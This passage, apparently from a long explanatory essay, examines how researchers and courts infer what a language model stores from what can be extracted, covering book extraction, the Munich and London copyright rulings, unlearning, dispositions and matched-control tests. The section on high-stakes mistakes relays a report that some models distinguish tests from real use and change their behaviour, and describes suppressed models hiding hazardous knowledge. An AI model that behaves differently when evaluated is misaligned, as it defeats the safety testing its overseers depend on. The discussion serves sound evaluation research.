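# Inferring what a neural network stores from what can be elicited from it

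## The inference from output to storage, and its converse

A language model is a neural network that produces text. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers, and nobody can read a fact or a paragraph directly from them. People who want to know what a model contains therefore mostly use elicitation, which means any procedure meant to make the model reveal what it contains. If the content comes out, they conclude that it was already in the weights (the inference to storage), and if it doesn't, they conclude that it was never there (the inference to absence). Lawsuits, safety tests and much research depend on one of these inferences.

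The inference from output to storage is strongest when a model reproduces a whole novel. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's model Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue the text a few dozen words at a time. After that, they gave it only its own output, plus a chapter heading whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter. The model produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. It is hard to see where the text could have come from other than the weights.

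The second inference, from a failed test to missing knowledge, can be wrong because a model may store knowledge that it fails to show. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested models on biology that serves as a harmless proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. Two groups of models scored far below an untreated model, and close to guessing on some versions of the test. The researchers had filtered the subject out of one group's training data. The other group had trained on the subject, and the researchers had then suppressed it with circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. Next, the researchers trained both groups a little further on unrelated encyclopedia text. The filtered models did not improve, but the suppressed models quickly began to answer correctly. Unrelated text can hardly have taught them virology, so they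 must have stored the knowledge while they were failing.

### How a model produces text

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, puts fifty tokens at roughly 37 English words. The text a user supplies is the prompt. The model uses its weights and the prompt to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs can differ. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats for the next one.

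During pretraining, an algorithm goes through a large body of text and sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. (The models in the biology experiment had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens, which is modest.) Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small dataset. It is one way developers turn a model that only continues text into a chatbot that follows instructions and declines some requests. Both kinds of training change the weights, but a prompt does not, which is why it matters so much whether a piece of text came from the prompt.

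Since the model picks one token after another, the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and a passage of n tokens:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Such products shrink quickly as passages get longer. If each token has a probability of 90%, a fifty-token passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and a hundred-token passage has about 0.003%. To have one chance in a thousand, a fifty-token passage needs an average of about 87% per token. Ordinary prose is much less predictable than that. In the book study, Cooper and colleagues therefore took a high probability for a long training passage as evidence that the model had memorized it, meaning that the model gives the passage a higher probability than comparable text it never saw. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce memorized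 text in its output.

### The two arguments

Let C be the content in question: a passage, a fact or an ability. The inference to storage runs like this.

1. The model's output contained C.
2. C did not come from the prompt.
3. The elicitation did not teach C to the model.
4. C was not so predictable that a model without it would have produced it anyway.
5. The model did not work C out afresh from other things.
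6. So C was in the weights beforehand.

Inferring storage from output is an argument by elimination, and it fails if any other source of the output remains possible. Cooper points out that a chatbot that responds to "Repeat after me" with the first line of *Harry Potter* has copied the line from its prompt. A model that passes an exam after fine-tuning on the answers may have stored none of them before. A phrase like "I am" appears in almost any English text, so producing it doesn't show that a model stored a particular one. A model that gives the product of two large numbers may have multiplied them, in which case its weights held a way of multiplying and not that answer. Researchers disagree about what "in the weights" should mean, but the loose sense is enough for now. When a model outputs three hundred pages of a novel, few other sources remain to be ruled out.

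A court in Munich accepted an argument of this kind in November 2025. GEMA, a German collecting society for music, had got ChatGPT to reproduce the lyrics of nine songs and sued its maker, OpenAI. The judgment, published in the Bavarian state's legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), includes both sides' arguments. GEMA argued that if lyrics go into a system in training and the same lyrics come out, one should normally assume that the system stored them. It added that its prompts had not provoked the lyrics and that a chance match was too improbable. OpenAI replied that its model holds no particular training texts, only patterns from the dataset as a whole. It also said that the outputs were inconsistent and that GEMA had provoked them by trying its prompts several times.

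The court sided with GEMA. A prompt as simple as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos" was enough to convince it, even though it did not know exactly what was in the training data (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). According to PwC's *LG München*, the court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance. OpenAI's argument about inconsistency was weak, because sampling varies the output even when a text is very probable. The complaint about repeated attempts is stronger. Assessing it would require knowing how often such prompts succeed, and how often they would have succeeded with lyrics that were not in the training data.

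The inference to absence is shorter.

1. The procedure did not elicit C.
2. If C had been in the weights, the procedure would have elicited it.
3. So C is not in the weights.

The argument for absence is valid, but it assumes that the procedure would have elicited the content if the model had stored it. That assumption was false of the suppressed models in the biology experiment. A model can also store a fact but fail to produce it under one wording of the question, or have an ability that it was fine-tuned not to show. Arguing for storage therefore requires knowing how the procedure behaves when the content is missing, while arguing for absence requires knowing how it behaves when the content is present.

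### What a success and a failure are worth

Nobody is ever quite certain of these premises, so it helps to turn both arguments into a single question about probability. For any result, take the ratio

P(result | C stored) / P(result | C not stored)

and multiply the odds that C was stored, as they stood before the test, by that number. A ratio above 1 favours storage and a ratio below 1 favours absence. If it is close to 1, the result is worth next to nothing, however impressive it looks. "Repeat after me" has a ratio of about 1, because a capable model copies an unfamiliar sentence as readily as a familiar one.

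Suppose the odds of storage start even, and a procedure succeeds on 30% of stored items and 0.04% of items that are not stored. The 30% (the procedure's sensitivity) is invented. The 0.04% is a false-positive rate that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) obtained in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* for fifty-token passages of Wikipedia that postdate the model's training. If the procedure succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.0004 = 750, and the probability of storage rises from 50% to about 99.9%. If it fails, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.9996, or about 0.7, and the probability falls only to about 41%.

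The lopsidedness arises because success almost never happens without storage, whereas failure is the usual outcome whether or not the item is stored. Cooper and colleagues write in the same paper that a failure under their test is not evidence against memorization. That is a sensible rule about what researchers may claim, but it is a little too strong as a statement about probability. If a procedure succeeds more often on stored items, its failure must lower the probability of storage somewhat. Ten failures in a row would bring the 50% down to about 3% if they were independent, but they rarely are, because whatever blocks one prompt, such as suppression or a habit of refusing, tends to block the next nine as well.

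Failure can also be stronger evidence than success. A procedure's miss rate is the share of stored items it fails to elicit. If the procedure succeeds more often on stored items than on others, failure shifts the odds more than success does when the false-positive rate is higher than the miss rate, and less when it is lower. Multiple-choice questions are an example. The biology quiz came from WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions with four options each, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Suppose a model with the fact answers the question correctly 95% of the time (again an invented figure), and a model without it picks the longest option.

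| Illustrative procedure, from even odds | Succeeds if stored | Succeeds if not stored | Probability of storage after success | Probability of storage after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting a long passage | 30% | 0.04% | 99.9% | 41% |
| One multiple-choice question | 95% | 46% | 67% | 8% |

A right answer is now only weak evidence that the model stores the fact, while a wrong answer is strong evidence that it doesn't. But the 95% figure holds only if nothing stops the model from giving an answer it stores. A suppressed model may do no better than guessing, in which case a wrong answer is weak evidence too.

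Inferring that content is absent is difficult in practice because it depends on the procedure's sensitivity, which is hard to estimate. Researchers can estimate the false-positive rate fairly easily with a negative control, by running the procedure on content the network cannot have stored, such as a book published after training ended. To estimate sensitivity, they need a positive control, which is content they know is stored. Often they can know this only by having already elicited the content, and testing on previously elicited content makes any procedure look more sensitive than it is.

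The starting probability of storage also matters. In the book study, Cooper and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized, on average, about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books used to train several models. If the starting probability is 0.6% instead of 50%, the success in the example above raises the probability of storage to about 82%, which is still high but no longer close to certain. A starting probability of 0.6% would be far too low for a famous book such as Orwell's *1984*, practically all of which the same model has memorized.

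### Where mistakes are expensive

The inference to storage currently has its largest financial consequences in copyright law. In the United States, statutory damages can reach $150,000 for each infringed work, and a court that regarded a model as an infringing copy could order its destruction. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to pay damages and to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, both in the model and in its outputs, or face fines of up to €250,000 per breach. That first-instance judgment was not yet final. In 2026 the same court held that the music generator Suno copies songs because the originals can be extracted from it. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), this contradicted an English ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. With so much at stake, bad measurements spread quickly. Cooper publicly objected to *Alignment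 Whack-a-Mole*, a paper on recovering books from fine-tuned models, after actual and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing it. Its headline figure counted matches of as few as five words. Underestimating storage harms authors, because a court that sees a low average rate of memorization may conclude that the problem is marginal, even when the model holds nearly every page of a particular novel.

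Tests of factual knowledge have lower stakes, but far more people run them. Someone who mistakes a lucky or well-guessed answer for knowledge will rely on the model for facts it doesn't have. They may also pay for new training data after a wrong answer, when a better question would have elicited the right one. To limit guessing, O'Brien and colleagues removed every quiz question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

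Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The danger is assuming that the model no longer stores information just because it fails to produce it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned models that had apparently lost a set of facts on some of those facts. The models then recovered at least 88% of their earlier accuracy on other facts from the set, which could not be guessed from the training examples. A developer who had trusted the low score would have released the information along with the model, and if the weights were public, the copies could not be recalled. Filtering the information out of the training data seems more durable than unlearning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites studies in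 which undoing data filtering took orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute.

Developers also test new models for dangerous abilities before release. If they wrongly infer that a model can't help someone build a weapon, they will release it without the safeguards it needs. The sensitivity of these tests is uncertain and may be getting worse. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* relays the report's warning that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Too much caution, however, means adding safeguards that a harmless model doesn't need and that get in the way of legitimate work. Anthropic accepted these drawbacks in 2025, when it switched on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make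 such weapons.

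## What it means for a network to store something

To infer storage from elicitation is to claim that some content was "in the weights" before anyone elicited it. A technician can easily check such a claim about a file on a laptop by pointing to the 1s and 0s that make up the file. Lemley and Cooper point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) that even the people who build a language model typically don't know where a particular piece of information sits in it. Researchers therefore define storage either by how the model would have differed after different training (the informational and counterfactual definitions) or by what it does now (the probabilistic and dispositional definitions). Llama 3.1 70B stores the first *Harry Potter* book under all four definitions, but whether a model stores multiplication, deduced facts or skills depends on the definition.

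### Four definitions

The informational definition comes from work on unlearning, in which Deeb and Roger asked whether a fact had been removed from the weights or had only become harder to access. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. The definition compares a model trained in our world with the same model trained in an imagined world where the organization was founded in 1949 and every document gives that year. The weights carry the information if they differ predictably between the two worlds, rather than only by the chance variation between any two training runs.

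In symbols, let Y be the answer to the question, θ the weights after training, and U an unlearning procedure. The procedure has completely removed the information if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It is zero only when the two are statistically independent. Someone who studied the unlearned weights forever would then guess the year no better than someone who had never seen them. If the two years are equally likely beforehand, the most the weights can reveal is one bit.

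Nobody can retrain a large model in thousands of alternative worlds, so researchers try to extract the answers from the model they have. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts their accuracy into a lower bound on the mutual information between the weights and the answer. Suppose a procedure that uses only the weights picks the right one of two equally likely answers 90% of the time. The mutual information must then be at least 1 − H(0.9), or about 0.53 bits, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If the procedure is right only half the time, the lower bound is zero, but the weights may still hold information that the procedure failed to use. Deeb and Roger therefore write that high accuracy means the mutual information has to be high, while accuracy near chance means only that it is probably low.

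The definition covers only answers that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, but not 1949. Even with that limit, the definition is very permissive. Almost any document shifts the weights a little, and a shift too small for anyone to use can still make the mutual information greater than zero. That suits people who worry about misuse, since an attacker will try to extract whatever is there. But it also means a model "stores" a great deal that nobody could ever extract.

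Copyright researchers usually want a stricter definition. Under the probabilistic definition, which underlies the word "memorized", a model stores a text when training has led it to give that specific text an unusually high probability. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a loaded die that lands on three 95% of the time. Given any fifty tokens of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B has a more than 95% probability of producing exactly the next fifty. The high probability may also be spread over several near-copies that differ by a comma or a spelling, so looking only at the exact wording can understate what the model has memorized.

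Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* shows how this differs from the informational definition. Llama's training data included the book, but when Lemley and Cooper gave the model the novel's opening sentences, the model's continuation was not Kadrey's text. Its narrator still introduced himself as James Stark, also known as Sandman Slim, though neither name was in the prompt. So the model had information about the novel, perhaps from reviews, but as far as anyone could tell, it had not memorized the text.

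"Unusually high" needs a baseline, and the counterfactual definition supplies one by leaving the item out of training. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues set it out for language models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). The score of a text x is

mem(x) = E[performance on x | trained with x] − E[performance on x | trained without x]

where each average runs over many models trained on different random subsets of the data. The subtraction takes away whatever the model would have predicted anyway. (A cheaper substitute is to compare the text with a closely matched one that the model never saw.)

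The score depends heavily on what the researchers leave out. The WHO's founding year appears in a great many documents, and removing any one of them changes nothing, so no single document scores highly even though the model has clearly learned the year. If the researchers removed every mention, the score would rise sharply. O'Brien and colleagues did roughly this for a whole subject when they filtered biology out of the training data. The score is also an average over many training runs, so it describes a way of training better than it describes a particular model, such as one that is the subject of a lawsuit or about to be released.

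### Why "would produce it if asked" is not enough

Most people probably have the dispositional definition in mind, on which a model stores whatever it would produce under suitable conditions. Storage is then a disposition, like fragility, which a glass has even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers once hoped to define dispositions with simple conditionals, such as that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. On this approach, a model stores a fact if and only if it would state the fact if asked.

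C. B. Martin gave counterexamples to this view in "Dispositions and Conditionals" (1994). On this view, a wire is live exactly when current would flow from it on contact with a conductor. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, that detects when a conductor touches a dead wire and instantly makes the wire live. Current would flow on contact, so the conditional is true, yet the untouched wire is dead. A reversed device cuts the power to a live wire at the moment of contact, so the conditional is false even though the untouched wire is live. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if testing for it would create or destroy it.

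Fine-tuning can be an electro-fink. If a researcher fine-tunes a model to bring out an ability, and the training examples teach that ability, then the model "would show it if tested" even though it lacked the ability before the test. Conversely, a developer could in principle build a model in which any fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was meant to expose.

Another problem is masking, in which something stops a disposition from showing itself but leaves it in place. In an example from Mark Johnston, a glass packed in protective material doesn't break when struck, but it is as fragile as ever. Fine-tuning a chatbot to refuse certain questions may mask what it stores in much the same way. A filter that deletes copyrighted text from a chatbot's output before the user sees it is also a mask, since it isn't part of the model and can't change what the weights hold.

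David Lewis's "Finkish Dispositions" (1997) proposes a repair for finks. Roughly, the object must have some internal property that would cause the response if the object kept that property throughout the test. This is easy to apply to networks because the internal property is the weights. If they are held fixed, fine-tuning can no longer create what it was meant to detect. Fine-tuning then provides only indirect evidence, since it uses a changed model to learn about the original one. Lewis's repair doesn't solve the problem of masks, because the packed glass keeps its internal structure and still doesn't break.

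The usual answer to masks is to require suitable conditions, but that can count too much as stored. In its dispute with GEMA over song lyrics, OpenAI gave its chatbot thirteen riddles and told it to join the answers, according to the Munich regional court's written judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025). The riddles included another word for "without breath", six times six, and the surname of the goalkeeper in Germany's 2014 World Cup team. The answers combined into lines from the choruses of two of the songs, "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". OpenAI wanted to show that a user can provoke lyrics from a model, and it did, but the riddles had specified the words one by one.

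Lemley and Cooper draw the line with the help of Microsoft Word. Word contains every letter needed for *Hamlet*, and the digits of pi may contain the whole play, but to get the play out one would have to put it in. A file name, by contrast, retrieves a file while carrying almost none of its content. What counts is how much of the content the person asking has to supply. (One proposed definition makes this exact by comparing the length of the shortest successful prompt with the length of the text.)

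A workable dispositional definition is that a model stores some content if a procedure can elicit it without changing the model's weights or supplying the content itself. A model lacks the content only if every such procedure would fail, and researchers can try only a few of them.

### Products, deductions and skills

| Case | Informational | Probabilistic | Counterfactual | Dispositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
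| A product the model computes but never saw | Undefined, since the answer could not have been different | No, since other unseen products are just as probable | No, since there is no example to remove | Yes, unless working it out is excluded |
| A fact that follows from two others | Yes | Only if the model favours a particular wording | No, if only statements of the conclusion are removed | Yes, if the model combines the two |
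| A text spread over many weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model does worse without it | Yes |
| An ability, such as translating French | Only if recast as a question about the training data | Doesn't apply, since there is no single text | Yes, if the model does worse without the relevant data | Yes |

The informational definition fails for arithmetic, because the product of two numbers could not have been different. It fails both for 7 × 8 = 56, which a model has very likely memorized, and for the product of two five-digit numbers that never appeared together in its training data. The natural fix is to vary the training text instead of the fact. If every multiplication table on the internet had given 7 × 8 as 54, the weights would have been different. The five-digit product has no such text to vary, and if the model computes it correctly, the weights hold a method. Lemley and Cooper discuss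 a similar case, the video game *No Man's Sky*, which generates new planets when a player arrives at them. They expect that a court would say the planets were not in the game beforehand, although the algorithm and the raw material were.

Deduced facts are harder to classify, because the definitions conflict rather than merely fail to apply. Suppose the training data contain statements that an obscure chemist was born in Ghent and that Ghent is in Belgium, but no statement that the chemist was born in Belgium. If the chemist had been born in another country, the data and therefore the weights would have been different, so the weights carry the information. But the conclusion's counterfactual score is zero, because there is no sentence stating it to remove from the data. It seems most accurate to say that the model stores the two premises and, if it can combine them, derives the conclusion.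 A correct answer doesn't show whether the model stored the conclusion or derived it. Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by testing facts that nobody could realistically infer from one another or from the rest of the training data. One of their datasets pairs invented names with random birth years.

An ability, unlike a sentence, covers an unlimited number of outputs, most of which have never existed. If a model's weights store the ability to translate French, they carry out some procedure that works across many inputs. The probabilistic definition is no use here, because a model can have this ability without any single text being probable. The counterfactual and dispositional definitions handle abilities well, and safety testers implicitly use them when they ask whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

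### Whether a network holds separate items at all

A network uses the same weights to produce many different outputs. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1991) that networks therefore cannot have separate beliefs. They trained a tiny network to judge sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. Then they trained another on the same sixteen plus "Fish have eggs". Many of the second network's weights differed from the first's, and no part of it corresponded to the added statement.

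People ordinarily think of beliefs as separate things, any of which can cause an action without the others. A detective may have two beliefs, either of which would expose a suspect's lie, and it makes sense to ask which one actually led the detective to accuse the suspect. That kind of question has no answer for the small network, because every weight contributes to every judgment. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs as ordinarily understood.

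The philosopher Andy Clark replied that individual weights are the wrong place to look. Statistical analysis of a network's internal activity can reveal orderly groupings, in which similar inputs produce similar patterns. Two networks with quite different weights may share the same groupings, so there can be higher-level structure that isn't visible in a list of weights. This doesn't fully answer the argument, because activity lasts only as long as the network is processing an input, while beliefs are supposed to persist. But the question of storage doesn't require a full answer, since none of the four definitions requires an item to have weights of its own. If a model produces the text of *Harry Potter* after a prompt of a few words, it stores that text, however widely the text is spread across its weights.

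The argument still has force when it comes to removal, because if items aren't stored separately, it may be impossible to remove one without affecting the others. Jing Huang, Diyi Yang and Christopher Potts studied this in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) by continuing to train existing models on data with chosen passages inserted. Better-trained models memorized the passages more readily. To reproduce them, the models relied on the same general language abilities they use for any other text. Unlearning methods often failed to remove the passages and also made the models worse at language. This evidence suggests that verbatim memory is intertwined with general ability rather than stored separately.

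A model may need to store little information specific to one passage, as a rough calculation shows. For books that a model cannot have seen, such as sequels published after its training, Lemley and Cooper report that the probability of generating the true text lies between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. Memorization can raise such a probability to 95%, which corresponds to about 53 bits of information starting from 10⁻¹⁶ and about 90 bits starting from 10⁻²⁷. A fifty-token passage stored as plain text takes up more than 1,500 bits. The model's general knowledge of English and storytelling accounts for the difference.

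Some scholars conclude from facts like these that the text isn't really in the model. Adi Haviv and colleagues (2026) compare extraction to brain scanning, in which a program can use brain signals to reconstruct a picture that a person is looking at. The picture appears only after the program has added its own assumptions. Lemley and Cooper answer that extraction involves no second system of this kind, because the model under study generates the text itself. That seems right, since the general knowledge of English that helps to rebuild the passage is in the same weights.

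### Two courts on copies in weights

Within days of each other in November 2025, a Munich court decided that a model's weights contain copies of works it was trained on, and a London court decided that they do not.

The facts were tested more thoroughly in the Munich case. Both sides accepted that the nine song lyrics were in OpenAI's training data. GEMA's lawyers gave the chatbot simple prompts with web search switched off. Some of their queries went to a customized version that they had instructed to act as an expert who knows all song lyrics. The answers departed from the originals in places but were clearly recognizable. The court, LG München I, concluded that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form. It held that a model meets this standard if statistical information gained in training lets it generate probable sequences of tokens that recognizably reproduce a lyric.

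That test combines the probabilistic and dispositional definitions. The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify a distinct data record inside the model. It noted that some JPEG images scatter their information throughout the file, and that an MP3 is legally a copy even though it discards part of the original sound. German scholars are divided over this. Förster (2026) lists Hofmann, who finds the treatment of copying convincing at its core, and Peukert, who objects that the parameters represent no particular work. Peukert's objection resembles the argument about "Fish have eggs" and can be answered the same way, since a text can be stored in weights that also store other things.

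In the English case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* reports that by the time of the trial, Getty had dropped its claims about the model's outputs, and had dropped its claims about training for lack of evidence that any took place in Britain. The remaining question was whether Stability had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy", namely the model. The judge, Joanna Smith, held that it had not. In the passage quoted by Wiggin (2025), she accepted that exposure to Getty's pictures had altered the weights, but called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

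The main factual difference is that the parties in London agreed that the weights stored no visual information from the training images, according to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty argued that the model became an infringing copy simply because making it involved copying. Under the definitions, Getty relied on a causal trace and offered no text or picture that the model could reproduce. Smith was surely right that a trace is not enough, because by that standard every model would be a copy of everything in its training data.

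Smith's (2025) finding in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion stores no works at all is less secure as a statement about the technology, because it rests on what the parties agreed. Stability AI's former chief executive once described the model as two billion images compressed into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, far too little to hold them all, but a few heavily repeated images could take up much more than the average. Lemley and Cooper cite research that extracted training images from Stable Diffusion. Smith also recounts that Getty's experiments, part of the trade mark evidence, produced pictures with distorted versions of its watermark. The training data included watermarked Getty pictures, so the model had evidently kept something of the mark, whether or not it had kept any photograph.

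The two courts also applied different law. The Munich court applied a European rule that covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", including indirect and temporary copies, and considered it irrelevant that the lyrics were fixed only as probabilities. The London court faced a narrower question. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains that the imported article may be intangible, but must be or contain a copy that amounts to a reproduction under the British statute. JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* reads the ruling as protecting only models that don't store or reproduce works. If that is correct, an English court could still find against a language model that recited lyrics on request. So The Freelance goes too far in treating the German position as a direct contradiction of the English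 one. The tension is over Smith's description of weights as learned patterns, which fits a language model equally well, but which the Munich court did not regard as a reason to deny that there was a copy.

Both rulings are under appeal. The OpenAI case is before Munich's higher regional court, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI*. Getty has taken its case to the Court of Appeal, with a hearing announced for 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The Munich court's later ruling against Suno, on 31 July 2026, involved hits such as "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young", as n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) reports. The EU's top court is also considering a Hungarian case against Google. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot,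 according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Liability for answers wouldn't settle whether the weights are a copy.

American courts have not yet decided whether a model contains a copy of a work it can generate. Lemley and Cooper expect them to look at how easily the work comes out, so that Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. The hard cases are works that appear perhaps once in a thousand attempts. Lemley and Cooper tentatively think that such a work is not legally a copy. A model can generate more different texts than there are atoms in the observable universe, and nobody would say that it stores them all. If the other 999 outputs exist only once the model generates them, the same may be true of the one that matches the book.

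They also give the best reason for doubting this. The matching text might have a probability of one in a thousand while each alternative has one in a hundred million, making the match 100,000 times as likely as any other text. A decoding rule that searches for the most probable sequence could then return it every time, using the same weights. There may be good legal reasons to consider how much effort extraction takes. But that effort depends partly on the decoding rule, which can change without changing what the model has stored.

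## Stored text or predictable text

When a model continues a passage from its training data word for word, it may have memorized the passage, or the passage may have been easy to predict. A person can often finish the last sentence of a software licence they have never read. Researchers distinguish between the two explanations by measuring how long the match is and how often the same model produces equally long matches with text it cannot have seen.

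### How researchers measure extraction

The standard test takes 100 consecutive tokens from a training document. The first 50, called the prefix, go into the prompt, and the model must generate the other 50, called the suffix. In the simplest version, the researcher uses greedy decoding and counts a success only if the output matches the suffix exactly. Developers often report the success rate when they release a model.

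Greedy scoring records only a yes or a no, which discards a lot of information. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 49% at one point and another token 51%, greedy decoding picks the wrong token and the whole suffix counts as a failure. Yet if the model gives every other token in the suffix a probability near 100%, sampling would produce the suffix almost half the time. Probabilistic scoring avoids this problem by feeding in the prefix and the true suffix together and multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each true token. Since this requires no sampling, it can measure probabilities far too small to observe by collecting outputs. A common variant allows only the forty most probable tokens at each step, so a suffix with even one token outside that set scores zero.

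Researchers can loosen either test to accept near-copies, such as outputs within five token edits of the suffix. A suffix has too many near-copies to add up all their probabilities, so the loosened probabilistic test gives only a lower bound on their total probability.

### Why length matters

The developers of the language model OLMo 2 32B published its training data, so researchers can check what it was trained on. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues tested it on Wikipedia with suffixes of every length up to fifty tokens. When the suffix was a single token, greedy decoding got it right for 65% of passages from the training data, but also for 58% of passages from entries dated after the training data ends. With fifty tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.02%. The rate for unseen text falls much faster as the suffix gets longer, because a model that is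 only predicting has to be right fifty times in a row.

Some long texts are predictable, so length alone doesn't show that a model has stored a text. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues faced this problem in 2021, in the first paper on extracting training data from large language models. They called a string extractable if some prompt made it the model's most probable continuation. Since "Repeat after me" would make any sentence count, they used only short prompts. Their first results still included many false positives, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or one phrase repeated over and over. To filter these out, they compared the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model, or with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink the text. They kept only text to which the large model gave an unexpectedly high probability.

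Even a passage that was in the training data can pass an extraction test because it is predictable. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, in *Guess or Recall?* (2026), studied passages from the training data of Pythia, a family of research models, for which the model, given 32 tokens (the prefix), exactly reproduces the next 32 (the suffix). They called a passage guessed if the suffix continued an obvious pattern or largely repeated the prefix, and recalled otherwise. One guessed passage is drawing code in which each line raises the same two numbers by one. One recalled passage comes from a news article that appears 783 times in the training data.

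Dentan and his co-authors then trained small classifiers on the models' attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The classifiers distinguished guessed, recalled and non-memorized passages, scoring at least 89% on each class. Repetition in a text shows up directly as diagonal lines in the attention patterns, which makes these scores less impressive. But their conclusion that a "significant proportion" of extractable passages are guesses follows from how much of the suffix is already visible in the prefix, so it doesn't depend on the classifiers.

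### The matched comparison

Cooper and colleagues replace the various filters with one general procedure. They first choose controls, which are texts the model cannot have seen but that resemble the texts under test in source, format and length. For the Wikipedia experiment, they drew 5,000 passages at random from entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, when OLMo 2's training data ends. They drew 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024.

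Researchers score the training text and the controls with the same model, decoding rule and kind of prompt. Anything that raises scores whether or not the model trained on the text, such as repetitive wording or a prompt that leaks the target, then raises the controls' scores too.

The researchers use the control scores to set a threshold. They first choose a false-positive rate, which is how often they are willing to claim memorization wrongly. If they choose 0.1% and have 5,000 controls, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. They claim that the model memorized a passage only if the passage scores above the threshold, and otherwise make no claim either way.

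The same rule can be written as a p-value. For a passage s and N controls,

p̂(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

Suppose four of the 5,000 controls score at least as high as the passage. Then p̂ is 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%, and the passage passes. If the model had never seen the passage, the passage's score would be one more draw from the same pool as the controls. It would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 ranks, so it would land in the top five with a probability of 5/5,001. Statisticians call this a conformal test. It assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed, but it can't give a p-value below 1/(N + 1), which is 0.02% here, so stronger claims need more controls.

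The guarantee is an average over possible sets of controls. For any one set of 5,000 controls, the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.2%. The guarantee also applies to only one passage at a time. Someone who tested 5,000 unseen passages at the 0.1% level should expect about five false claims, so a publisher who searched its whole catalogue and presented only the hits would need a stricter threshold.

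The test also depends on how well the controls match the texts under test. If the controls are harder to predict, the threshold is too low and the test produces too many false claims of memorization. If some of the controls quote older text that the model has memorized, the threshold is too high and the test misses real memorization. The second problem occurred in the Wikipedia experiment, where twelve of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff.

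The first problem is harder to rule out. Part of the gap between the two sets could come from stored facts rather than stored wording. An article from 2024 is often about events from that year, so the model lacks information about the subject as well as the text. It may predict the wording of a 2022 article better because its training data covered the same events elsewhere. This matters most for short suffixes, where a stored name or date may be enough to complete the sentence.

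### What a match says about the training data

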